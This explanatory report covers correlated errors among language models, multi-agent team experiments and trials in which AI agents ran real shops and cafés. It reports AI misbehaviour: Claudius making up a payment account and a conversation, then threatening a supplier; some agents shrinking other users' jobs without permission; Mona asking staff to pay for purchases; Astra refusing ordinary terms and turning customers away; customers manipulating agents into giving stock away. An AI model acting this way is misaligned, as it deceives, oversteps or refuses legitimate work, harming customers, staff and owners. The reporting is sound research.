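Chen (2026) proved in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise correlations are not enough to determine how often all the models are wrong together. That rate limits the accuracy of votes, cascades and routers (components that choose which model answers), because none of them can produce a right answer that no model gave. In a test of 67 models, all of them failed on 5.2% of competition mathematics problems, more than twice the rate predicted from pairwise correlations. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, but it means no such combination of these models could have scored above about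 95% on that test. Getting close to the limit is also difficult. Four routers that Chen tried on a pool of 15 models gained almost nothing over the best single model.

### A maker and a checker at the refund desk

Suppose the maker gets 500 of 10,000 refund claims wrong. The checker decides every claim for itself and is also wrong 5% of the time. When the two disagree, the claim goes to a person. As before, a referral costs $5.60 and a wrong decision $80. Because the decision is yes or no, the checker misses an error whenever it is wrong about the same claim. This happens on a share

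p² + φ × p × (1 − p)

of all claims, where p is the error rate of each model and φ is the correlation between their errors.

| Correlation (φ) | Errors missed | Errors caught | Correct decisions rejected | Monthly cost of errors and reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 475 | 475 | $7,300 |
| 0.4 | 215 | 285 | 285 | $20,400 |
| 0.8 | 405 | 95 | 95 | $33,500 |
| 1 | 500 | 0 | 0 | $40,000 |

Without a checker the errors would cost $40,000, so even a checker whose errors are strongly correlated with the first model's is worth having if it is cheap to run. But a company that assumes the errors are independent may give the pair too much authority. If the errors were independent, only 0.28% of the decisions on which both models agree would be wrong, compared with 2.3% at a correlation of 0.4. Under the cost rule, an $8,000 claim goes to a person once the chance of error reaches 2.05%, so a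 company that wrongly assumed independence would let the models decide claims it should refer.

A low rejection rate can also mislead. As the correlation rises from 0 to 0.8, the share of decisions the checker rejects falls from 9.5% to 1.9%. A manager could easily conclude that the maker had improved.

### How often models share mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' wrong answers on two large sets of multiple-choice questions from public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they took the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

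| Question set | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |

They also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. There too, the models' ratings tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction.

More accurate models had more correlated errors. On Helm, the researchers' regression implies that two models from different companies with average accuracy would share about 60% of their wrong answers, and that two models one standard deviation more accurate would share about 74%. Coming from the same company added only about two percentage points. One model from Google and one from the firm Writer gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Some of the agreement among strong models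 may come from mistakes in the answer key, since every good model would give the same correct answer to such questions and be marked wrong.

Models choose the same wrong answer more often than they would by guessing at random, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

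The 60% figure from Helm covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not mean that a checker would miss 60% of errors. Suppose a refund system can pay in full, pay in part, send a replacement or refuse, and the maker gets 500 claims wrong. If the checker is also wrong on 200 of those claims, and makes the same mistake as the maker on 60% of the 200, it misses 120 of the 500 errors, or 24%. For a yes-or-no decision, two models that are both wrong always agree, so the agreement figure is useless.

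### What makes a checker effective

Tests of checkers measure the miss rate more directly. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 openly available models on nine sets of problems. They calculated how much accuracy would rise if a system kept generating answers until the checker accepted one. The gain was largest when the checker came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked its own work. Models that solved the problems better were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or others in their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Gains were largest on mathematical and logical problems. Many refund claims depend on facts that a checker can't work out by reasoning, such as whether a parcel arrived, so checking may help less with them.

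Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the model that had produced the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these with a review by a strong model from another company raised this to 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not clearly beat two reviews by the other company's model, so the improvement may have come from that model's ability rather than from combining different models. A cheaper model from a third company did no better than the original model. The comparison is less reliable because Song could not confirm that all the records of the same-model reviews were unedited.

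A checker built on the same model as the maker can still help if it works differently. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists four possible advantages: it can compare several attempts at the task, concentrate on one claim at a time, look up evidence that the maker missed, and follow checks written by people or drawn from earlier failures. At the refund desk, a same-model checker that consults the carrier's delivery record might therefore catch more than a different model that reads the same forged receipt. An AI manager that runs on the same model as the shopkeeper and reads only the shopkeeper's account has neither a different model nor separate evidence.

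### When a model marks another model's work

Companies also use models as judges to score other models and decide which to buy. Kim and colleagues tested this by treating one model's answers as the answer key. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones.

Suppose the judge is right on 90 of 100 questions and a weaker model on 70. Both are right on 68 questions, and they give the same wrong answer on another six. The judge marks these 74 answers correct because they match its own, so the weaker model scores 74 instead of 70. If a model related to the judge was also right on 70 questions and shared 68 right answers and eight wrong ones with it, that model would score 76. A stronger model might be right on 95 questions and share 89 right answers and three wrong ones with the judge. It would score only 92, because the judge would mark its other six right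 answers wrong.

A retailer that chose its refund model this way could pick a model related to the judge over a better one. Kim and colleagues recommend using known right answers to correct the scores separately for each pair of judge and model, because the size of a judge's bias depends on which model it is scoring.

### When many firms use similar models

Correlated errors also matter across companies. If three lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of good borrowers and their errors are independent, all three refuse one good borrower in 8,000. If they use the same model, all three refuse one in 20. Researchers call this reliance on the same or similar models algorithmic monoculture.

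Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés. Each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 employers chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used a variety of language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) examined how training affects whether models reject the same job applicants. They tested ten models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. In each trial, a model chose between two invented applicants for a vacancy. The researchers counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the applicant in fewer than half of the trials. Post-training raised the share of such applicants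 from 5.6% to 17.3%. The share would be about 1% if each model picked a favourite at random, and about half if the models always agreed, because one applicant in every pair would lose.

Most of the increase came from greater agreement about skills and other qualifications, which is partly what an employer wants. But post-training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants. After post-training, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for applicants who appeared to be 45 or older and 14.5% for those who appeared to be 35 or younger. The exclusion rate depends heavily on the test. When the models instead rated one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, it was below 1% before post-training and around 50% afterwards. The rate rose in both designs, but neither result is a forecast for a real labour market. All ten models were also fairly small, so that they could run on a single chip.

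Shared screening may nonetheless benefit applicants on average. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg argued in 2024 that employers still have to fill their vacancies, so about the same number of people find work. Applicants the shared model favours receive several offers and can pick the job they like best, and the vacancies they turn down go to others. When employers disagree about applicants, many people get only one offer and have to take it.

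The simulations by Kim and colleagues supported this. With 60 applicants and 30 jobs, the people who were hired got jobs they liked better when every employer used the same model. Shared screening also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Sending 30 applications instead of one made a person about seven times as likely to be hired when employers ranked applicants at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used the same model. Employers did worst with a single randomly chosen model and best with the latest model from each company. The latest models' errors were more correlated than those of a random mix, but employers still did better with them because each model was more accurate.

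This argument weakens the claim that monoculture harms applicants in general, but it doesn't help the people the shared model misjudges. The measure of how much people liked their jobs covered only those who were hired. If the model undervalues older applicants, the same people can miss out in every round of hiring while others have more choice. The argument also applies less well to lending than to hiring. Lenders don't have a fixed number of loans to make, so when they all refuse a creditworthy person, someone else doesn't necessarily get a loan instead.

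Even if each firm trains its own model, the models may make the same mistakes because they learned from the same data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) studied this mathematically in *Monoculture Robust Learning*. When an error depends on random choices made during training, firms can reduce joint failures by retraining with different choices. That doesn't help when the data contain nobody from a particular group. If the group makes up 0.1% of applicants, a random set of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of leaving it out, and a set of 5,000 has less than a 1% chance. Training each model on a separate sample makes the errors independent, but keeping every model accurate then requires much more data.

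### Choosing models that fail differently

The simplest way to reduce shared mistakes is to buy models from different companies. How much this helps varies by test. On medical questions, Turkmen and colleagues found correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. Chen used a different measure and found a much smaller gap, with 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them on a mixed set of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set.

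Choosing the most dissimilar models can backfire, because weak models look diverse. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Kim (2026) found that one diversity measure, the share of questions that two models don't both get right, rose almost exactly in line with the models' average error rate. Kim also tested every possible three-model vote on three sets of questions, and the vote beat its best member in 10%, 5% and 0.6% of cases. A company may not know in advance which model is best, but even when Kim picked the best member using separate questions, the vote won in only 16%, 13% and 3% of cases.

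Turkmen and colleagues tested a method that accounts for both accuracy and overlap. It starts with the most accurate model, then repeatedly adds the one whose answers provide the most new information about the right answer. With five models, the error rate on the medical questions was 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. With six models on a general knowledge test, the error rates were 14.1% and 14.9%. A simpler rule that penalised models for giving similar answers picked several weak models, and its error rate on the medical questions levelled off at around 17.3%. The first method requires many past cases with known answers, which a retailer may lack for the claims it refused.

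Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, avoided the need for known answers by comparing how models write. They gave 38 models the same open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair's responses compressed together using file compression, which works better when responses have similar structure. They then chose groups of five models that differed most on this measure, after correcting for the length of the responses and the characters they used. On ten sets of test questions, majority votes by these groups gave 11.4 wrong and 72.4 right answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 wrong and 71.6 right for other groups of similar accuracy. The remaining questions had no majority answer. Choosing models whose responses differed in meaning removed fewer errors.

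If the same proportional reduction held for a refund vote that got 500 claims a month wrong, it would prevent about 50 of those errors, saving $4,000. This is a useful saving because choosing a different group of five need not cost more. But in the maker and checker example, reducing the correlation from 0.4 to zero would save about $13,000, and none of the tested selection methods comes close to making models independent.

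## Controlled tests of teams of AI agents

The tests of votes and checkers compared models that answered separately. Agents in a team divide the work and read one another's messages, so how a company arranges them can add or remove errors. To isolate that effect, researchers give a single agent and several differently organised teams the same tasks, model, tools and computing budget. Any consistent difference in results should then come from how the agents are organised. Without a fixed budget, a team might do better only because it used more computing.

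### One agent against a team on the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, structure and task set. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

- Separate agents: three agents work without contact, and their answers are simply joined together.
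- Coordinator: one agent divides the task among three others and checks their work.
- Debate: three agents discuss the task over three rounds.
- Hybrid: a coordinator directs the agents, who can also message one another.

| Type of task | Single agent's success rate | Separate agents | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 62% |
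| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Software engineering | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |

The paper's headline figures, 80.8% better than a single agent and 70% worse, are relative changes. The first is a rise from 35% to 63% in financial analysis, and the second is a fall from 57% to 17% in planning. Across all tasks and team structures, teams did 0.3% worse on average than a single agent.

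Financial analysis suits a team because agents can study news, company filings and operations at the same time, and a coordinator can combine their findings. In the crafting game, each step depends on the one before. Teams assigned one agent to look up a recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and used much of their budget on messages. The office tasks, which involve email, calendars and customer records, are the closest to ordinary business. Debate was the best structure for them, at 66%, only three points above a single agent.

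Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. That rule correctly predicted 15 of 16 results on the two benchmarks with the fewest tasks. But the statistical term that directly measures the effect is no longer significant once the analysis allows for similarities among results from the same benchmark. Kim and colleagues call this their most robust finding based on a different term, which mostly reflects how hard each task is.

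They also built a formula that picked the best structure in 87% of the cases they had set aside to test it. For three newer models doing web research, it predicted that the hybrid team would be best, but teams with a coordinator or a debate did better every time. A company would therefore be safer comparing structures on its own past cases than relying on the formula.

### Two measures of error amplification

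People often quote the same paper as showing that separate agents amplify errors 17.2-fold and that a coordinator limits this to 4.4-fold. Those figures do not describe how often teams fail. The paper has a separate measure for that, the task-level factor:

team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate.

In software engineering, separate agents failed on 56% of tasks and single agents on 48%, so separate agents failed about 1.2 times as often. Kim and colleagues put the typical range for this ratio at 1.1 to 1.3, although individual tasks vary more. In planning, separate agents failed 1.9 times as often as single agents. In financial analysis, teams with a coordinator failed less than 0.6 times as often as single agents.

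The figures 17.2 and 4.4 are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the trace, the log of everything the agents wrote and did. They cannot be ratios of failure rates, because if a single agent fails on half its tasks, a team's failure rate can be at most twice as high. It is unclear what 17.2 means for agents that never communicate, since the paper records no coordination failures for them. After adjusting for other features of the teams, the researchers found no significant overall link between this measure and success.

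If a single agent at the refund desk gets 500 of 10,000 claims wrong, a task-level factor of 1.2 means 600 wrong decisions and $8,000 in extra losses. Mistaking 17.2 for the task-level factor would give an estimate of 8,600 wrong decisions.

### When no agent is responsible for the whole result

A team can also go wrong when every agent does its own part properly. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, keeping the model and the task the same but letting computing costs vary. The manager split the program into eight parts, and the coders could not message one another.

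The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14, so staying within it meant missing at least half the cases.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program detected sepsis at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 cases. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only one to five points with two weaker models. Because treating fewer patients saves money, the result is mainly evidence about how teams trade safety against cost, and less about how well they program.

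The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from social psychology for people's tendency to act less when others could act instead. Agents that each code one part of a program may never run the finished version on patient records, so none of them notices that it misses sepsis. An agent that does notice may treat the problem as outside its task. Companies often want agents to stay within their assigned tasks, but here it meant that no agent was looking after the patients.

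To test this explanation, another Claude model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the whole program, seen harmful results and tried to fix them. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the gap to four points. This is good evidence for the explanation but not proof, because the researchers observed the behaviours rather than assigning them.

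Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety, or to report concerns to the manager, did not reliably close it either. A group chat helped on two models.

Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification worked best. The manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the complete program, with authority to change any part of it, and wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing the work. The table shows the increase in the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the original team.

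| Model | Group chat | Specification only | Safety lead only | Both | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54 points | 54 | 79 | 84 | 59 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 | 16 | 23 | 29 | 36 |
| Opus 4.6 | −3 | 7 | 38 | 36 | 35 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 5 | 16 | 19 | 1 |
| Opus 4.1 | 6 | 11 | −1 | 11 | 5 |

The safety lead and the specification seem to work in different ways. Teams with a safety lead tested the whole program more often and fixed more of the problems they found. The specification barely changed how often teams tested, but it appears to have made each coder more cautious. The extra caution raises costs because catching more sepsis cases means paying for more treatment.

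The retailer's refund system would have the same weakness if no agent checked how many honest customers it refuses. A specification could set a limit on wrongful refusals. A lead agent could then run the whole system on past claims and change any part that pushed wrongful refusals above the limit.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a news recommender that had to attract views while avoiding misinformation. Teams again did worse on safety, by 12 to 17 points on four models but by only three points on Mythos Preview. A model's general ability therefore doesn't predict the size of the gap. The lead and specification were again the most reliable remedy. The three behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, so diffusion of responsibility explains this result much less well than the earlier one.

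### Consulting proposals

In the same study's test closest to office work, agents wrote consulting proposals for ten invented clients. Some requests were ordinary, such as managing a hospital's costs, and others were ethically fraught, such as predatory lending or getting around sanctions. The study compared a single consultant agent with a flat team of eleven agents and a team of twelve in which a partner delegated through four managers. The instructions were either neutral or put business first. Another Claude model then scored each proposal from 1 to 7 on eight ethical criteria.

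On Opus 4.1, teams scored clearly lower than the single agent under both sets of instructions. On Opus 4.7, with business-first instructions, the flat team scored 0.81 points lower than the single agent and the layered team 0.95 points lower. The gaps were smaller on the other models. On Opus 4.1, adding an ethics lead that had authority over the team but stood outside the chain of delegation raised the team's score above the single agent's. Adding both the ethics lead and a written specification worked best.

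The size of these gaps is uncertain because many runs are missing from the analysis. For Opus 4.7 with business-first instructions, 81 of the 150 single-agent runs had no usable score, mostly because calls to the scoring model failed. When Srinivasan and colleagues used only the four clients with complete data, the gaps were 0.68 and 0.51. For Sonnet 4.6, up to 124 of 150 single-agent runs were missing, including those in which the agent wrote no proposal. If many of those were refusals to do unethical work, excluding them makes the single agent look less ethical than it was.

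### One shared agent or one for each user

Agents in the sepsis and consulting teams shared a goal. In a company, agents may act for different people who want the same stock, budget or appointment. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving all users with teams in which each user had their own agent. It tested five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on 77 scenarios in four settings. The shared agent produced better group results on average in every setting, even when the separate agents could message one another.

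In one setting, researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the team completed work worth 30% of the best possible total, compared with 64% for the shared agent. Without messages between agents, the team completed 7%. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission. Runs in which this happened usually had higher total scores, so a manager who looked only at the total could miss how some users fared.

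In a setting with shared food orders and bookings, agents often acted before reading their messages. One user in each group made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. Other agents had sent this request to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of cases, but the request was in that agent's working context in only 47% to 67% of cases when it ordered. A single agent shared by the users honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

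Which remedy worked depended on the cause of the failure. With a lead agent, teams of every size used their computing budget better. Letting only a lead place the food orders and bookings made almost no difference, because the lead could still miss messages. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 episodes, 73% succeeded if the agent could not check out until it had read its messages, compared with 46% when nothing was changed.

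In a simulated clinic, teams of Opus 5 agents booked 71% of urgent patients in time and rebooked anyone who lost an appointment. Clearer instructions about booking urgent cases raised this success rate to 95%, compared with 84% for the shared agent without those instructions. Separate agents can therefore work well if a company knows which failure to prevent, but these researchers found the right fixes only after studying the failures.

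### How one error spreads

Agents can also spread a false statement to one another through their messages. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted in one agent's instructions an outdated notice about a change of data source, then tracked how many agents relied on it. They tested six popular software frameworks for building teams of agents. In five, every agent eventually accepted the error, including in some teams with a reviewer.

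The layout of the team determined how the error spread. In a chain, it moved forward one agent at a time. In a star, where a central agent directs the others, it jumped to nearly all the others once the central agent accepted it. In a mesh, where agents broadcast to one another, it reached nearly all of them within three steps. In the two star frameworks, an error planted in the central agent reached all the agents, while one planted in an outer agent reached 10% to 16%.

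The researchers model the process by assuming that each agent that holds the error passes it to a neighbour with probability β in each round. An agent with k such neighbours then accepts it with probability

1 − (1 − β)^k.

With the β of 0.37 estimated for a mesh, the chance of acceptance is 37% with one neighbour and 75% with three. The formula treats each neighbour's influence as independent, but agents built on the same model may well have correlated errors.

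Xie and colleagues also argue that errors do more harm when they are corrected late. Stopping an error at step 2 left one round of contaminated work, compared with 3.9 rounds at step 6. But their measure counts the bad material produced before the correction, so it is bound to grow with delay and does not show that agents resist late corrections.

An error that reaches every agent does not always make the final answer wrong, but it can do much more harm than an error that reaches only one. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how both kinds of error affected accuracy in six team layouts, using three Qwen models and questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. An error in the input shared by all the agents reduced accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, while an error given to only one agent reduced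 it by about two to four. The largest model was the most accurate before the errors were added, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when the shared input was wrong.

The two studies are consistent if agents can often recover from a colleague's mistake but have little to check false information against when they all start from it. For the retailer, a wrong date in the refund policy that every agent reads is probably more dangerous than one agent's misreading of a receipt. The planted notice was hard to reject for a similar reason, since it came with the authority of an agent's instructions.

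*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that errors shrink as work passes along a chain of agents. In its tests, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.42 to 0.27 over three agents, although factual accuracy slipped from 78.9% to 76.9%. But the reported averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama 3 always went third, so the lower final score may reflect a difference between the models rather than correction by the chain.

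### From test tasks to companies

The finding that structure affects results is likely to carry over to other teams, because it appears with several developers' models and in very different tasks. The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over. The sepsis and consulting experiments used only Claude models, and even among those the sepsis gap ranged from about one point to 59, so these results can't be used to predict how a team built on GPT or Gemini would behave. Support for the idea of a safety lead is broader than the evidence that one works, since the experiments with leads in *Worse Together* also used Claude teams.

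Many of the tasks also force a conflict that a company would face only some of the time, such as when it can't meet both its safety and cost goals, or when resources are scarce. The tests show how agents act in these conflicts, but not how often the conflicts arise at work. A refund desk does face a milder version every day, because it must balance the risk of paying false claims against the risk of refusing valid ones. The tests are also short and have no real customers, unlike the trials in which agent teams run shops.

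The office tasks have a different problem, which is that single agents succeeded on only 63% of them. A retailer is unlikely to delegate refunds to a system that is right on fewer than about 90% of claims. When a single agent is already that accurate, a team has less room to improve on it and more room to do worse.

A company can also increase its computing budget, so a team that does worse than a single agent on an equal budget could still be worth paying for if the extra computing makes it more accurate. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, a team with a coordinator took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent. If the retailer's cost rose in proportion, from 5 cents a claim to 20, the team would cost an extra $1,500 a month for 10,000 claims. It would recover that amount by preventing 19 wrong decisions a month at $80 each.

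## Trials in which AI agents ran real businesses

Since 2025 a few companies have given AI agents real money and let them run small businesses. The agents dealt with paying customers, human staff and laws that the experimenters did not control. But an agent running a business makes many kinds of decision at once, so a loss at the end does not show which decisions were bad. The trials also differed in how much the agent could do alone and how much people did for it.

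### Project Vend

In early 2025 Anthropic put its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office, in a trial run jointly with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. The shop had a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for paying. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves and, without telling the agent, acted as the wholesaler.

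Claudius, the AI agent running the shop, lost money. It was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, and it refused requests for dangerous instructions. But when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. The shop's value fell most steeply because Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

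Claudius also gave discounts to people who argued for them. One employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Anthropic expected better tools and instructions to fix many of these mistakes, but it never established what triggered an episode that began on 31 March 2025. Claudius invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer.

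### The second phase and the manager agent

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop did much better in its second phase. Claudius now ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. It had a customer database, a web browser, stock records showing what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely ended. Claudius still could not pay suppliers, so it had to check with a person before every purchase.

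Anthropic also added a manager agent, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers. Cash refused more than 100 of these requests but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

A fall in discounts therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a shop is giving away less money. Suppose a shop gives away $350 a month through 100 discounts of $2.50 and 10 refunds of $10. If the number of discounts falls by 80% and the number of refunds triples, the total is still $350. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money in spite of its manager. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, as research on correlated errors would predict. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" through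 the night.

Required procedures helped more. Anthropic instructed Claudius to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting either. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both were more realistic. A separate agent for custom clothing and gifts also did well, which Anthropic attributes partly to the clear division of roles. A refund desk could similarly require its agent to look up the delivery record before deciding.

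Anthropic did not test these changes separately. The models, tools and instructions all changed over the same months, and employees grew tired of haggling, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

### Customers who tried to trick the agents

One engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with one side later paying the other any difference from the market price. If onions had risen to $1 a pound, the shop would have owed $140. A 1958 American law bans such contracts, but neither agent noticed, and they were ready to go ahead until another employee told them.

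Other employees exploited the agents' confusion about who had authority. When one employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard, though it had no power to hire anyone and the $10 an hour it offered was below California's minimum wage. It also accepted without evidence that a whole department had voted on a name for the manager agent, and then announced that an employee called Mihir was the new chief executive.

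Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the arrangements from both phases. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business lost hundreds of dollars. Few customers would put so much effort into getting free snacks, so the test is weak evidence of how often an ordinary shop would lose its stock this way. But the agents' defences failed against determined people, and a fraudster who finds one method that works can use it again.

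### A shop and a café with human staff

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), agents made all the business decisions, and Andon Labs helped with ordering and physical work for a fee. In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to businesses with employees and rent.

Its founders signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, a company credit card and $100,000. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reported that Luna decided what to sell and at what price. Luna also hired staff, and in August dismissed one employee for being late, leaving their post and charging snacks to the shop's card. By September, $60,000 of the $100,000 was left, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model. A reporter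 from the news site SFGate, quoted by Slashdot, visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers.

Accounts differ on how much Luna decided on its own. *On Running a Real Business*, a page on the shop's website written in Luna's name, gives examples of orders and staff schedule changes that no person approved first. SFGate's reporter wrote that people still had to approve every decision. A clerk called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off, but he also told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, "It's almost like I'm running the store". He sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back because he did not want to leave the sales floor unattended. If employees ignore bad instructions, the shop's results will make the agent's judgement look better than it is.

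Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026 with a budget of about $21,000. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described the café's AI agent, Mona, as having full operational authority. Baristas made the coffee, and Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini, handled almost everything else. Within weeks the café had made more than $5,700 in sales, but less than $5,000 of the budget remained. An Associated Press story in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) noted that much of the spending went on one-time setup costs.

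Mona did well at setting up the café. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It did worse at routine ordering. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When fresh tomatoes spoiled, it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. The staff put the strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf, according to Andon Labs' own account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026).

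Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that Mona could no longer access old orders once they fell outside its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. That could explain the repeated orders for supplies, but not the eggs. It could also explain why setup went better, since few setup tasks depend on earlier purchases.

Some of the problems fell on employees. A barista told the news agency AFP that Mona messaged him at all hours of the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for purchases himself (*Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, carried by Nova News). The café's accounts would not show any of this as a loss. The barista was happy with his salary, and Petersson said that Andon Labs would have stepped in if Mona had paid badly, so the agent's authority had an unstated limit.

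Gemini lost $6,000 running the café before Andon Labs replaced it with a GPT model, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*. The change did not make the café profitable. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café made fewer than 10 sales on most days, and that on many days the model cost at least as much as the café took in. The café had drawn 50 to 80 visitors a day in its early weeks, but they were curious about the experiment, so its first month would have overstated demand for the coffee.

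### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

On 5 December 2026 Andon Labs published a trial called Make Me a Million-Bench (MMM-Bench), in which GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, email and the ability to start helper agents. The agents had to invent a product that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot, deliver it within 24 hours and make refunds easy. They could not contact strangers to make sales.

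All 15 businesses lost money. The table combines the revenue Faisal reports with the results for each business in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

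Astra came first because it spent the least. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business, and it turned away customers because it read the 24-hour rule too strictly. According to Andon Labs, Astra had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, adds that this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data. The conclusion was still correct over these 77 hours, because a business that spent nothing would have beaten all 15.

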